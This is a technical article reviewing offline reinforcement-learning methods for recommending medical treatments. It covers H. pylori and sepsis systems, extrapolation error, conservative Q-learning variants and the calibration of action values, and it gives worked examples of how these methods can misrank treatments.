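The formula above fits the published scores much better than q = 2p − 1, which would follow from the plain squared-error loss the paper also mentions. Across the registry, 88.6% of treatments succeeded. At that rate, this formula gives a typical score of 0.87, while q = 2p − 1 gives about 0.77, which is lower than the average score of any drug combination. The last column below uses the formula above to convert each average score into an approximate success rate.

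| Treatment (each includes an acid-reducing drug) | Average Q score | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pylera, a capsule of bismuth, metronidazole and tetracycline | 0.92 | 93% |
| Clarithromycin, amoxicillin and bismuth | 0.90 | 91% |
| Clarithromycin, amoxicillin and metronidazole | 0.89 | 90% |
| Clarithromycin, amoxicillin and tinidazole, in sequence | 0.89 | 90% |
| Clarithromycin and metronidazole | 0.86 | 88% |
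| Clarithromycin and amoxicillin | 0.85 | 87% |

These scores happen to be close to the success rates, but scores for less successful treatments would not be. A treatment that works 70% of the time would score 0.57. The same rise in success also adds different amounts to the score at different points on the scale. A rise from 70% to 80% adds 0.18, while a rise from 85% to 95% adds only 0.12.

Some scores are for options that a doctor could not prescribe. The records of 11,810 patients had no usable dose for the acid-reducing drug, and the system treats these patients as a separate dose category. That category's average score was 0.89, compared with 0.88 for high doses. Higgins and colleagues suggest that most of these patients had received high doses.

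The researchers trained 500 networks on different samples of the registry to see how stable the recommendations were. Each patient received 50 recommendations, all from networks trained without that patient's record. For 65.5% of patients, more than half of the recommendations were for one of the two bismuth treatments in the table. For 15.5%, more than half were for clarithromycin, amoxicillin and metronidazole. For the remaining 19%, no treatment category accounted for more than half.

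The 19% counts the two bismuth treatments as one category. Counted separately, Pylera won a majority for 30.4% of patients and the other bismuth treatment for 18.1%, or 48.5% together. So another 17% of patients had a majority for bismuth but not for either treatment, which brings the share without a majority for any single treatment to 36%. (The paper's text labels the remaining 51.5% as patients recommended the metronidazole combination, which contradicts its own figure of 15.5%. The number matches the sum of 15.5%, 17% and 19%.)

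The researchers had also tested the method on simulated patients. When one treatment worked 90% of the time and every other treatment 70%, the best version of the method found the right one for 99.9% of patients. In the registry, the average success rates of the four leading treatments are only about three percentage points apart.

In the main result, 94.1% of the 2,988 patients whose doctors had prescribed the recommended treatment were cured, compared with 88.1% of the other 35,061. The paper calls this six-point difference an improvement, but it is only an association. As in the sepsis example, doctors chose the treatments, and the patients who received the recommended one may have been easier to cure. Region was among the strongest predictors of what the system recommended, and antibiotic resistance, local prescribing habits and the quality of follow-up can all vary by region. Leaving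 out patients who did not finish their treatment could also make drug courses that many people abandon look more effective than they are.

Even without these differences, the comparison would not show that personal recommendations help. If Pylera works better than the older two-antibiotic treatments, patients whose treatment matched the recommendation would do better than the rest even if the system recommended Pylera to everyone. A test of personalisation would compare the system's choices with giving every patient the single best treatment that their allergies allow.

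The external test used 7,186 other patients, but only 128 of them had received the recommended treatment. Treatment succeeded in 92.8% of these 128 patients (95% interval 88.4% to 97.1%), compared with 87.4% of the rest. About 9 of the 128 treatments failed, compared with about 16 expected at the lower success rate. The association therefore appears in a second set of patients, but it rests on about seven fewer failures, and the new data do not remove the differences between patients who did and did not receive the recommended treatment. Higgins's team call for a prospective study and say their results do not necessarily show that the system makes better decisions than clinicians.

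### R-LLMC

R-LLMC returns to fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis, but its value model does not search all 25 combinations. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, first have a language model, a program trained to predict text, suggest what a clinician might do. Every four hours, the system works as follows:

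1. The language model reads the patient's current measurements as labelled text and gives each of the 25 combinations a probability. It learned these probabilities by imitating clinicians' recorded choices.
2. The system draws eight candidates at random according to these probabilities. Some are duplicates, and on average between four and five are different.
3. A separate value model makes two estimates of each candidate's action value. The system passes over candidates whose two estimates differ by more than about 0.036, unless all eight do, in which case it keeps them all.
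4. It takes the lower of the two estimates as each remaining candidate's score and recommends the candidate with the highest score.

Another language model then writes an explanation for the clinician. Because the choice is already fixed, a persuasive explanation cannot change it.

The random draw keeps recommendations close to what the language model predicts clinicians would do. If the model gives the top-ranked combination a probability of 10%, that combination has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of appearing among eight draws. At 1%, the chance is only 8%. Pei's team caution that a suggestion the model rates as likely may still have little support in the records.

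The reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death, discounted by 0.99 per step. Training is conservative because the target uses only treatments that clinicians gave, with more weight on the better ones. A score therefore estimates the outcome if clinicians provide good care afterwards.

On 500 held-out patients from the Boston database, fitted Q evaluation estimated a value of 0.685 for R-LLMC and 0.567 for clinicians. The main estimate, which combines such predictions with importance-weighted outcomes from the records, was 0.881 for R-LLMC and 0.667 for clinicians, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300).

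The importance-weighted part depends on very few patients. Its effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, so the weighted records carried about as much information as two equally weighted patients. One patient had two thirds of the total weight. The researchers also had to cap the weighting factors for 47% of the treatment steps. The interval leaves out the variation from retraining the models, so the true uncertainty is larger.

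The death-rate conversion used for the AI Clinician gives another reason for doubt. These records averaged just under ten steps, so under that conversion a value of 0.881 would correspond to about 2% of patients dying, but 15% actually died. Pei's team say their values should not be read as changes in mortality.

The disagreement check seems to make the estimates steadier without clearly improving the treatment choices. Without it, the main estimate for R-LLMC was 1.022, above the maximum possible return of 1. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the language model with a small numerical network that also imitated clinicians. Ranking its suggestions raised the fitted Q estimate from 0.583 to 0.769 without the check, but only to 0.711 with it, so the gain did not depend on using a language model. The two value estimates learn from the same records and targets, so they can agree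 and both be wrong.

At a hospital in Beijing, the team kept the language model, retrained the value model on local data and scored only vasopressor doses. Among 571 patients, the estimated advantage over clinicians shrank to 0.058, and its interval (−0.043 to 0.172) included zero.

Pei and colleagues also note that unrecorded clinical factors may distort the estimates, that the reward depends only on survival, and that the language model receives no clinical notes or earlier measurements. Their illustration of the clinician's screen includes a doubtful recommendation to continue fluid at the highest level for a patient with stable blood pressure and a normal lactate level who has already received a large amount of fluid. A reviewer in the illustration notices and lowers the dose, but the study did not test whether real clinicians would do the same.

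## Values for treatments rarely given to similar patients

The AI Clinician, the *H. pylori* AI-clinician and R-LLMC all limit the treatments they compare. This is sensible because an action value can be very inaccurate when few similar patients received the treatment, and ordinary Q-learning tends to select the values that are too high.

### How extrapolation error spreads

A neural network for the 25 sepsis dose combinations has one output for each combination and computes all 25 for every patient. Each record directly trains only the output for the dose the patient received. The other 24 also shift, because the outputs share most of the network's internal settings, but the record doesn't show what those doses would have done for this patient, so it can't correct their values. If no similar patient received a dose, its estimated value depends on how the network generalizes from other patients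 and other doses.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named extrapolation error and traced it to three causes. The records may contain no similar patient who received the treatment, or too few to show how often such patients get better or worse afterwards. Even with enough cases, training gives most weight to common treatments, so the network may fit the rare ones badly.

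The error then spreads as follows:

1. The network gives a value to every treatment in a patient's next state, including treatments with no support.
2. The method takes the largest of these values. A value that is too low usually does no harm at this point, because another treatment has a higher one. A value that is too high is likely to be the one taken.
3. The reward plus γ times this value becomes the Bellman target for the state before. The regression treats the target like an observed result, and the next round carries the error back another step.

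In the example of treatments A and B, suppose doctors had also tried an unusual drug on three more patients who did not improve on A, and all three survived. If the drug's true survival rate is 50%, this would happen one time in eight. Backward Q-learning would give the drug a value of 1.00, use that value as the target for every patient who did not improve on A, and raise A's score from 0.75 to about 0.95. B's score would stay at 0.70. For a newly admitted patient, A's lead over B would grow from 5 points to 25 because three patients were lucky at a later stage of treatment.

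A program that can experiment corrects such errors by trying the treatment, but one that learns from fixed records can't try it, so the errors stay. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup showed this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One program learned by controlling the robot, and a second used the same algorithm to learn from the first one's data. The second did much worse in every trial. In another test, the data came only from an expert, which is closer to the situation in a hospital. The program soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, because nothing in the data showed that they would fail, and its value estimates grew out of control.

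More data of the same kind may not help. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) trained several algorithms on 10 million steps of Atari games played by one partly trained program, and many of them played worse than that program. Earlier researchers got good results with similar algorithms on 50 million steps, but those steps came from every stage of a program's training and so covered a much wider range of play. If a hospital's doctors all treat similar patients the same way, even a large database of their decisions is more like the 10 million steps than the 50 million.

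### Why the highest score is usually too high

Even when scores are right on average, the highest one can overstate its treatment's value. Suppose ten treatments all have a true value of 0.70, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Estimating a survival rate of 0.70 from 84 patients would give about the same standard deviation. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.777 on average.

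Averaging over many patients doesn't remove this excess, because the highest score tends to be too high in every state. If a patient faces four such decisions in a row, and each regression adds new errors of the same size, the expected highest score rises from 0.777 at the last decision to 0.854 and 0.931 at the two before it, and to 1.008 at the first, which is impossible for a survival rate.

The ranking gets worse when some treatments were given to far fewer similar patients than others. Suppose all ten treatments are still worth 0.70, but nine have errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, equivalent to about 525 patients each, and one rare treatment has a standard deviation of 0.15, equivalent to about nine patients. The rare treatment now ranks first about 42% of the time, with an average score of about 0.84 when it does. It ranks last just as often, but no one chooses the treatment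 with the lowest score. Even if the rare treatment's true value were only 0.65, it would still rank first about three times in ten. A direct Q estimate of a policy's value is also too high, as happened with a stroke registry, because it uses the same scores that picked the policy's treatments.

Double Q-learning is a common partial remedy. One network picks the treatment and another supplies its value, so a chance error in the first is less likely to end up in the target. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) notes that the great majority of treatment studies relied on ordinary methods of this type. But double Q-learning does nothing about missing support, as *DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out. Two networks trained on the same nine patients can easily make the same mistake.

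### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Researchers have developed four main families of methods for estimating the values of rarely given treatments, and each changes the comparison between treatments differently. Suppose clinicians gave a common treatment to 90% of patients in the same state and a rare treatment to the other 10%. The true values are 0.70 for the common treatment and 0.75 for the rare one.

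Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) removes treatments that clinicians seldom chose. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues describe a version for a fixed list of treatments:

1. Train a model G to predict how likely clinicians are to give each treatment in each state.
2. In the next state, keep only the treatments for which G(a | s′) ÷ (largest G in that state) is above a threshold τ.
3. Set the target to the reward plus γ times the largest action value among the treatments that remain.
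4. Fit the action values to these targets and repeat. When recommending a treatment, apply the same filter.

When τ is 0, the method is ordinary Q-learning. As τ approaches 1, it imitates the clinicians' most common choice. The rare treatment in our pair has a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.11, so a threshold of 0.3 excludes it, while a threshold of 0.1 keeps it and it ranks first. The network still scores excluded treatments, so a reader who sees only the scores can't tell which ones the filter removed.

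The filter depends on the share of patients who received each treatment, not the number. At a threshold of 0.3, a treatment that 10% of patients received fails if clinicians gave the other 90% a single alternative, whether that 10% is 2 patients or 2,000. The ECMO study instead requires a minimum number of similar hours.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup prove that staying within recorded actions eliminates extrapolation error when the same action always leads to the same result. Patients respond less predictably, so even a treatment that passes the filter may have a score based on too few cases.

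*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used BCQ to decide each day whether to give loop diuretics, drugs that make the body shed water. It combined BCQ with a model that also avoids uncertain treatments, and left the decision to clinicians wherever the choice seemed to matter little. Across 36,570 hospital stays and 60 patient states, the final policy deferred to clinicians in 36 states, recommended their usual choice in 22 and departed from it in 2. The paper estimates that mortality among patients who passed through those two states would fall from 3.8% to 2.2%. The method's restrictions partly explain why the policy rarely disagreed with clinicians, so the rarity of disagreement is weak evidence that clinicians were right in the other 58 states.

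### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps every treatment in the comparison but lowers the scores of those that clinicians seldom gave. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual regression. For a single state, the method minimizes

α × [ Σ μ(a) Q(a) − Σ β(a) Q(a) ] + ½ × Σ β(a) [ Q(a) − y(a) ]²

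Here y(a) is the average Bellman target for treatment a, β(a) is the share of patients in this state who received it, and μ(a) is a second set of weights that add up to 1. The squared term is the ordinary regression. The term in the first brackets lowers scores in proportion to μ(a) and raises them in proportion to β(a), and α sets the strength of both effects. In the version that Kumar's team tested most, μ puts more weight on treatments with higher scores, so an inflated score gets a larger penalty.

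If each treatment has its own entry in a table and μ is fixed, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = y(a) − α × [ μ(a) ÷ β(a) − 1 ]

A treatment's value rises slightly if its share is larger under clinicians than under μ, and falls if its share is smaller. The decrease grows without limit as β approaches zero.

### How pessimism can reverse a correct ranking

We can apply this formula to the two treatments, with μ = 0.5 for each and α = 0.02, assuming the records are large enough for y to equal the true value.

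Common: 0.70 − 0.02 × (0.5 ÷ 0.9 − 1) = 0.709

Rare: 0.75 − 0.02 × (0.5 ÷ 0.1 − 1) = 0.670

A reader would conclude that the common treatment saves about four more patients in 100. In fact, the rare one saves five more. The size of the distortion depends on how often clinicians gave the better treatment:

| Share given the better treatment | Score of the better treatment (true value 0.75) | Score of the other (true value 0.70) | Ranked first |
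|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.570 | 0.709 | The worse one |
| 10% | 0.670 | 0.709 | The worse one |
| 20% | 0.720 | 0.708 | The better one |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.700 | The better one |

The order becomes correct once the better treatment's share passes about 16%. A low score may therefore mean that a treatment works badly or that it is rarely given. Counting the similar patients who received each treatment would help to tell the two apart.

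Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL widens the difference in score between the treatments clinicians tend to give and the ones that μ favours, and they call the method "gap-expanding." They also note that the scores of common treatments may be too high, as 0.709 is here. Their guarantee of a cautious estimate applies to the policy's average value, not to each score. Over several decisions in a row, the shifts accumulate because each altered score becomes part of the target for the previous decision.

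Changing the units of the reward, which is harmless in ordinary Q-learning, can also change the order of the treatments in CQL unless the analysts rescale α. If survival counts as 100 points instead of 1, the true values are 70 and 75, and the same α moves each of them by less than a tenth of a point, so the better treatment then ranks first.

### The case for pessimistic scores

This bias is intended when the goal is to choose a safe policy. Suppose the records cover only 100 patients in this state, 10 of whom received the rare treatment. A survival rate based on 10 patients has a standard error of about 14 points, so an apparent advantage of 5 points is very weak evidence that the rare treatment is better. It is then prudent to stay with the common treatment, and the penalty produces that choice automatically.

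Kumar and colleagues support this with two results. If α is large enough, the policy's true value is at least as high as the value its scores imply. Also, if the policy does worse than clinicians, the gap is, with high probability, no larger than a margin that Kumar and colleagues calculate. In experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, CQL often earned two to five times the return of earlier methods. Those experiments measured the policy's overall performance, though, and a policy can do well even if many of its comparisons between two particular actions are wrong.

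The argument is weaker when data are plentiful. With 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom received the rare treatment, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so a 5-point advantage is fairly clear. But β is still 0.1, and if α stays at 0.02, the ranking is still reversed. Kumar's team notes that the α needed for a cautious estimate falls as records accumulate. If analysts reduce α in line with the standard error, from 0.02 to 0.002, the rare treatment correctly scores higher, at 0.742 against 0.701 for the common one.

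The defence also assumes that someone will follow the policy. A doctor who instead reads the scores as expected outcomes may count a treatment's rarity against it twice, once through the lowered score and again through their own wariness of unusual treatments.

Tan and colleagues used CQL to set calories, protein and water every four hours for tube-fed patients in intensive care. Four levels of each give 64 possible combinations, but only 51 appeared in the records of more than 11,000 patients. Their penalty gives all combinations equal weight. In the one-step formula, this raises the score of any combination clinicians chose more than one time in 51 and lowers the rest. The researchers estimated mortality at 18.8% under their policy and 22.8% under clinicians. They derived these figures by relating estimated values to recorded deaths, and no patient has been treated under the policy.

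Nambiar and colleagues worried that CQL would keep recommending the treatments clinicians used most, even when those were poor choices. Using diabetes and sepsis records, they sampled rarer treatments more often during training and common ones less often. If this made the two treatments in our example equally common, both β values would be 0.5, the shifts would disappear and the scores would return to 0.70 and 0.75. They estimated that CQL with resampling led to better outcomes than either plain CQL or the clinicians' own care. But resampling adds no new patients, so if ten people received the rare treatment, using each of their records nine times leaves its score as uncertain as before and reduces the penalty that guards against error.

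### Putting a floor under the penalty

Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, criticize CQL because long training can push the scores of unfamiliar actions down without limit. *Cal-QL* (2023) introduced a correction that changes one term of the penalty. In the first sum, Q(a) becomes

max[ Q(a), V_ref ]

where V_ref is the state value under a reference policy, such as the one that produced the data. Once a score has fallen to this floor, the penalty stops pushing it down.

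In our pair, the clinicians' own policy has a value of 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.705. With the same α and μ as before, the rare treatment's score settles at 0.705 instead of 0.670, and the common treatment's stays at 0.709. The common treatment's false advantage shrinks from about four points to less than half a point, but it still wrongly ranks first. Choi and Xu make the same objection more generally, that both methods favor recorded actions even when those actions were poor.

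The name is short for "calibrated Q-learning," but "calibrated" here means only that a floor keeps scores from dropping far below those of the reference policy. It doesn't mean that 70 out of 100 patients with a score of 0.70 will survive. The method is also meant for programs that first learn from fixed data and then practise, where very low scores take a long time to unlearn, but hospitals can seldom offer that practice phase.

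The experimental evidence for Cal-QL is mixed. Choi and Xu ran the published code and could not reproduce the reported results for Cal-QL or CQL, whose performance varied widely between random starts. On one maze task, two simpler methods both came close to 100% success, although their reported rates were about 0% and 65%. But in Choi and Xu's own test with a real robot arm, Cal-QL raised the success rate at stacking cubes from 43% to 85%. Their alternative, RankQ, reached 89%. It trains the order of the scores directly by requiring actions from successful attempts to score higher than altered versions of them. That requirement would be risky in medicine because patients can survive despite a poor treatment choice.

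*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces excessive pessimism by using several recorded steps in each target, which draws the values closer to those of the behaviour policy. Each score then assumes later care closer to what clinicians usually give. In the example of A and B, A is worth 0.75 with the best later care and 0.675 with the clinicians' usual care. If a method moves A's score more than two thirds of the way from 0.75 to 0.675, B ranks first.

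### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the problem at its source by never asking for the value of a treatment that clinicians did not give. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced the method, which has three parts:

1. Fit a state value V(s) to the action values of the recorded treatments. Each squared error counts with weight τ if the action value is above V and 1 − τ if it is below. (This τ is unrelated to the threshold in BCQ.)
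2. Fit the action values to the target r + γV(s′).
3. Train a policy to imitate the recorded treatments, giving each one a weight of exp[ k × (Q − V) ], where k is a number that the analysts choose.

The fitted V is called an expectile. At τ = 0.5 it is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest value among recorded treatments. For our pair, V is 0.705 at τ = 0.5, 0.710 at 0.7, 0.725 at 0.9 and 0.746 at 0.99. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as the value of better-than-average actions. IQL therefore scores a treatment as if later care will fall somewhere between what clinicians usually did and the best of what they did. R-LLMC's target works similarly.

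IQL has no penalty for rarity, so with enough records it keeps the correct scores of 0.70 for the common treatment and 0.75 for the rare one. The policy can still favour the common treatment. With k = 10, the rare treatment's weight is only about 1.65 times that of the common one, which raises its share of the policy's choices from 10% to about 15%. A doctor who receives a recommendation from such a system needs to know whether it came from the action values or the policy.

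The network can still produce a score for a treatment that nobody received, and IQL does not correct it. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) adds a penalty based on distance. For each recorded step, the method measures how far the patient-treatment pair is from its ten nearest neighbours in the data. The closest 30% of steps keep their full reward, and the rest lose more reward the farther they are from their neighbours.

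On sepsis records, agreement with clinicians fell from 69% with plain IQL to 64% with the penalty. The average advantage over clinicians' choices rose from −0.017 to 0.014, but Wanjari calculated it from the learned scores, so it can't show that patients would do better. The penalty depends on the patient as well as the treatment, so a standard dose can score lower for someone with unusual measurements. This makes scores hard to compare between patients.

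### Ensembles and combined remedies

The fourth family trains several networks and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The score may be the lowest of the networks' values,

min(Q₁, …, Q_K)

or their average minus a multiple of their variance. The original BCQ uses a softer version with two networks, λ × (lower value) + (1 − λ) × (higher value), where λ is between 0 and 1.

Taking the lower of two networks' values can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the networks have independent errors, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for the common treatment and 0.15 for the rare one. The lower value is then too low by an average of 0.011 for the common treatment and 0.085 for the rare one. This reduces their scores from 0.700 to 0.689 and from 0.750 to 0.665, again putting them in the wrong order. Unlike the penalty in CQL with a fixed α, this one should shrink as more patients receive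 the rare treatment and the networks' estimates get closer.

As with R-LLMC's two estimates, the networks can agree and still be wrong. Kumar and colleagues compared predicted with actual returns on three datasets from the Hopper robot. On one, the lower of two networks' estimates was 3.7 million points too high, the lowest of 20 networks' estimates was 24,000 too high, and CQL's estimate was 43 too low. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) tries to make disagreement more informative by adding a training term that encourages the networks to differ.

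Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, applied both IQL and this ensemble method to mechanical ventilation. In the versions that choose from a fixed list, six ventilator settings gave 26,880 possible combinations, but only 1,870 (about 7%) appeared in the data. The team removed the rest because a method may overestimate the value of an unseen combination and choose it, even with pessimism built in. This filter is coarse because a combination that clinicians used for even one patient stays on the list for all patients.

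To estimate values for the remaining 1,870 combinations, Yousuf's team gave each setting its own value and added up the values in each combination. The estimate for a rare combination can then use data from common ones that share some of its settings. But a sum of separate values can't reflect a danger that arises only when two settings are combined. As an example of a combination that clinicians avoid, the researchers give a very small breath volume with very little oxygen, which could starve the body of oxygen.

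Simulated patients allow a more direct test of such rankings, because researchers can try every treatment on the same patient. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built a simulator for sepsis and dangerously low blood pressure, and included CQL among the methods to compare. Each patient-specific model in the simulator is trained on one person's record, guided by simple physiological equations. The simulator must therefore also extrapolate when it predicts the effect of a treatment that the person never received.

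## Calibration of action values

Without a simulator, researchers usually check action values against the outcomes in patient records. They group patients by predicted return and plot the share of each group that survived. A rising curve shows that patients with higher predicted returns survive more often, but not that the treatment with the higher action value is better for any particular patient.

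### Plotting survival against predicted return

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, drew such a curve from the records of 3,070 patients. They used CQL to recommend daily doses of glucocorticoids, steroid drugs that reduce inflammation. For the curve, they trained a second set of action values with SARSA, a method whose Bellman target uses the treatment the patient received next. They sorted patients into 20 groups by predicted return, and survival rose with predicted return.

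The curve tests the SARSA values, not the CQL scores used for the recommendations, because recorded survival reflects the later care that patients received. Even perfect optimal action values would look too high against it, as A's 0.75 does against a recorded survival of 67.5%.

A curve can also rise steadily when the scores are far too large. In the glucocorticoid study, the reward was 1 point for survival and −1 for death, and one version added up to 0.15 points a day for improvements in organ function and blood sugar. Since 38.6% of patients died, the average final reward was 0.614 − 0.386 = 0.23. Even if every patient had received the full daily bonus for seven days, the average return would have been about 1.28. Zhang and colleagues estimated the value of the clinicians' policy at 1.84 and that of the CQL policy at 1.94. Their estimate for the clinicians' policy is therefore too high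 by at least 0.56, more than five times the 0.10 advantage claimed for the CQL policy.

Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, compared the curves of several learning methods on records of 12,305 patients with sepsis and 1,601 with type 2 diabetes. For sepsis, neural fitted Q iteration and two methods based on imitating clinicians sometimes assigned higher returns to patients who were more likely to die. For diabetes, the bad outcome was high average blood sugar at the end of treatment. The risk of this outcome did not consistently fall as returns rose with those three methods, or with a form of double Q-learning that had passed the sepsis test. With the team's own method, Smart Imitator, risk fell as returns rose for both diseases.

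A curve that slopes the wrong way is a clear warning, but the problem does not show up in the study's mortality estimates. Perera and colleagues divided patients into categories by expected return and used the mortality in each category to estimate how many would die under each learned policy. These estimates were 16.0% to 18.6% for the three policies with unreliable sepsis curves, all below the clinicians' 21.4%. Smart Imitator's lowest estimate was 11.9%.

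Such estimates treat a difference between patients as an effect of treatment. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) estimated survival under each policy by reading it off the curve at the policy's average score. The clinicians' score of 13.19 corresponded to 81.3% survival, and the learned policy's 52.47 corresponded to 84.4%. But the patients at the high end of the curve may have been less sick, so we can't infer from their survival what different doses would have done for everyone else.

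The two scales in that study are also hard to reconcile. The reward was +25 for survival and −25 for death, so a rise of 3.1 percentage points in survival adds only about 1.6 points to the average return. The remaining 38 points of the gap would have to come from better organ function and lower lactate within 24 hours, which is probably more improvement than is possible for most patients.

### Perfect calibration with the wrong ranking

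A score is calibrated if, among all the cases given a score of 0.6, 60% survive. Suppose there are two types of patient and two treatments, and the four combinations are equally common in the records:

| Patient and treatment | Predicted survival | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 with A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Type 2 with B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Type 1 with B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Type 2 with A | 0.5 | 0.4 |

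Average survival is (0.5 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.6 among cases with a score of 0.6, and (0.6 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.5 among those with a score of 0.5. Calibration is therefore perfect, and the curve rises as it should. But the model ranks A above B for type 1 patients, who do better on B.

If doctors follow the scores, type 1 patients get A and type 2 patients get B, and 60% survive on average, compared with 65% if everyone got B. The model also predicts 60% survival for its own policy, so even checking the policy's average value would not reveal a problem.

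The ranking can even be backwards for every patient. Suppose chances of survival vary evenly over a wide range, doctors give A and B equally often to every kind of patient, and A raises survival by 5 points compared with B. A model gets each patient's average over the two treatments right but credits the 5 points to B. Now take all the cases with a score of 0.60:

- Half of them received B. Their average over the two treatments is 0.575, and 55% survive.
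- The other half received A. Their average is 0.625, and 65% survive.

Together, 60% of the patients survive, exactly as predicted. The same happens at every other score except near the ends of the range. The model has learned which patients are very sick, which is enough to produce a good calibration curve, but it has the treatment effect reversed.

A prediction that ignores the choice of treatment can also mislead. In an example from *2-Step Agent* (2026), a patient's outcome is a health score plus the treatment's effect times the dose, on a scale where doses can be negative. A perfectly calibrated tool predicts an outcome of 2 for a patient whose health score is 1. Past patients received an average dose of 1, so the treatment adds 1 point per unit of dose. A doctor who wrongly believes the average dose was −1 will conclude that the treatment subtracts 1 point per unit, and will withhold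 it when it would have helped.

*Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes several levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only the overall average to be right. Moderate calibration requires the average to be right among cases with the same prediction, as it is in the table above. Strong calibration requires it to be right for every combination of patient characteristics. This would rule out the reversed ranking, but the paper cites arguments that strong calibration is unattainable. It also warns against the common shortcut of treating the patients at highest risk on the untested assumption that they benefit most.

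### Bellman calibration

A score for a long series of treatments has no directly observed outcome to match, because few patients received exactly the later care it assumes. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare each score with its Bellman target instead. A state value v is Bellman calibrated for a policy π if

v(s) = average of [ r + γv(s′) ] among all states with the same v(s), when π chooses the treatment

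If a group of patients all have a value of 0.60, their next reward plus the discounted value of their next state should average 0.60. The true values of a policy always pass this test, but wrong values can pass too, because errors for different patients in a group can cancel. With a single decision and no later states, the test becomes ordinary calibration, so the table with two patient types passes it. The *Bellman calibration error* is the square root of the average squared mismatch across groups.

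Clinicians did not always choose as π would, so the records need an adjustment. For a patient who received treatment A in state s, van der Laan and Kallus use the target

Σ π(a | s) q(s, a) + w × [ r + γv(s′) − q(s, A) ]

Here q is a model's prediction of the Bellman target for each treatment, and w is the probability that π would choose the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that clinicians would choose it. The first part is the model's prediction under π, and the second part corrects that prediction using what happened to the patient.

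To see how the correction works, suppose π always gives rescue therapy to patients who do not improve on their first treatment, while clinicians gave it to half of them. The weight w is then 2 for patients who received it and 0 for the rest. True survival with rescue therapy is 0.60, but the model predicts 0.50. The target is 0.50 for patients who did not receive it and averages 0.50 + 2 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.70 for those who did. The average across both groups is 0.60, which matches true survival even though the model's prediction is too low.

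If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the corrections average zero and the target is again correct. Error remains only when both are wrong, a property called double robustness. In this example, a weight of 1.5 instead of 2 would give an average target of 0.575.

Action values allow a simpler version. The score already belongs to the treatment that the patient received, so no weight is needed, and the target is the reward plus γ times the average next action value under π. Recalibration then works as follows:

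1. Set aside records that played no part in training the scores.
2. Sort the recorded cases by their original score and divide them into bins.
3. Compute the Bellman target of every case, and give all the cases in a bin their average target as a new score.
4. Recompute the targets with the new scores and repeat the averaging in the same bins until the scores settle.

Van der Laan and Kallus recommend choosing the bins with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can rise or stay flat but never fall. Each flat stretch becomes a bin.

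The paper also proves a limit on how wrong the values can be:

value error ≤ √C ÷ (1 − γ) × (calibration error + refinement error)

The *refinement error* is the error that would remain after the best possible conversion of the old scores into new ones. Recalibration can reduce the calibration error but not the refinement error, because it can't separate cases that the model gave the same score. In the table with two patient types, the calibration error is 0, the refinement error is 0.1 and every score is wrong by 0.1. C measures how far the policy leads patients away from the kinds of states in the calibration records, and equals 1 if they don't drift.

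In simulations, recalibration helped most when the scores were informative but on the wrong scale. One learner stopped after four rounds of fitting, much as the ECMO study stopped after ten, so its scores left out later rewards. Recalibration cut its mean squared error by about 20%. Another learner was trained on records from before the reward changed, and recalibrating it with a small recent sample cut its error by 37%.

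The results for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, were more modest. The researchers trained action values for 11 policies on 20 random splits of the data. Recalibration reduced the Bellman calibration error to 77% of its original size and the error in the policies' estimated values to 98%, while the mean squared difference between individual scores and their Bellman targets stayed at 100%. The scores became more consistent on average within groups, with almost no gain in accuracy for individual cases. Simple straight-line and isotonic corrections sometimes made calibration worse.

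### Why recalibration rarely changes the recommendation

If the recalibration map g is strictly increasing, then g(Q(s, A)) is greater than g(Q(s, B)) whenever Q(s, A) is greater than Q(s, B). Every patient therefore keeps the same recommended treatment, even though the scores change. An isotonic map can give two different scores the same value, but it can't reverse their order.

A calibration map that decreases over some range could reverse the order of two scores, but it would do so for every patient with those two scores. In the table with two patient types, the score is 0.6 for type 1 with A and type 2 with B, and 0.5 for type 1 with B and type 2 with A. Any map that correctly ranks B above A for type 1 therefore also ranks A above B for type 2, which would lower type 2's survival from 70% to 40%.

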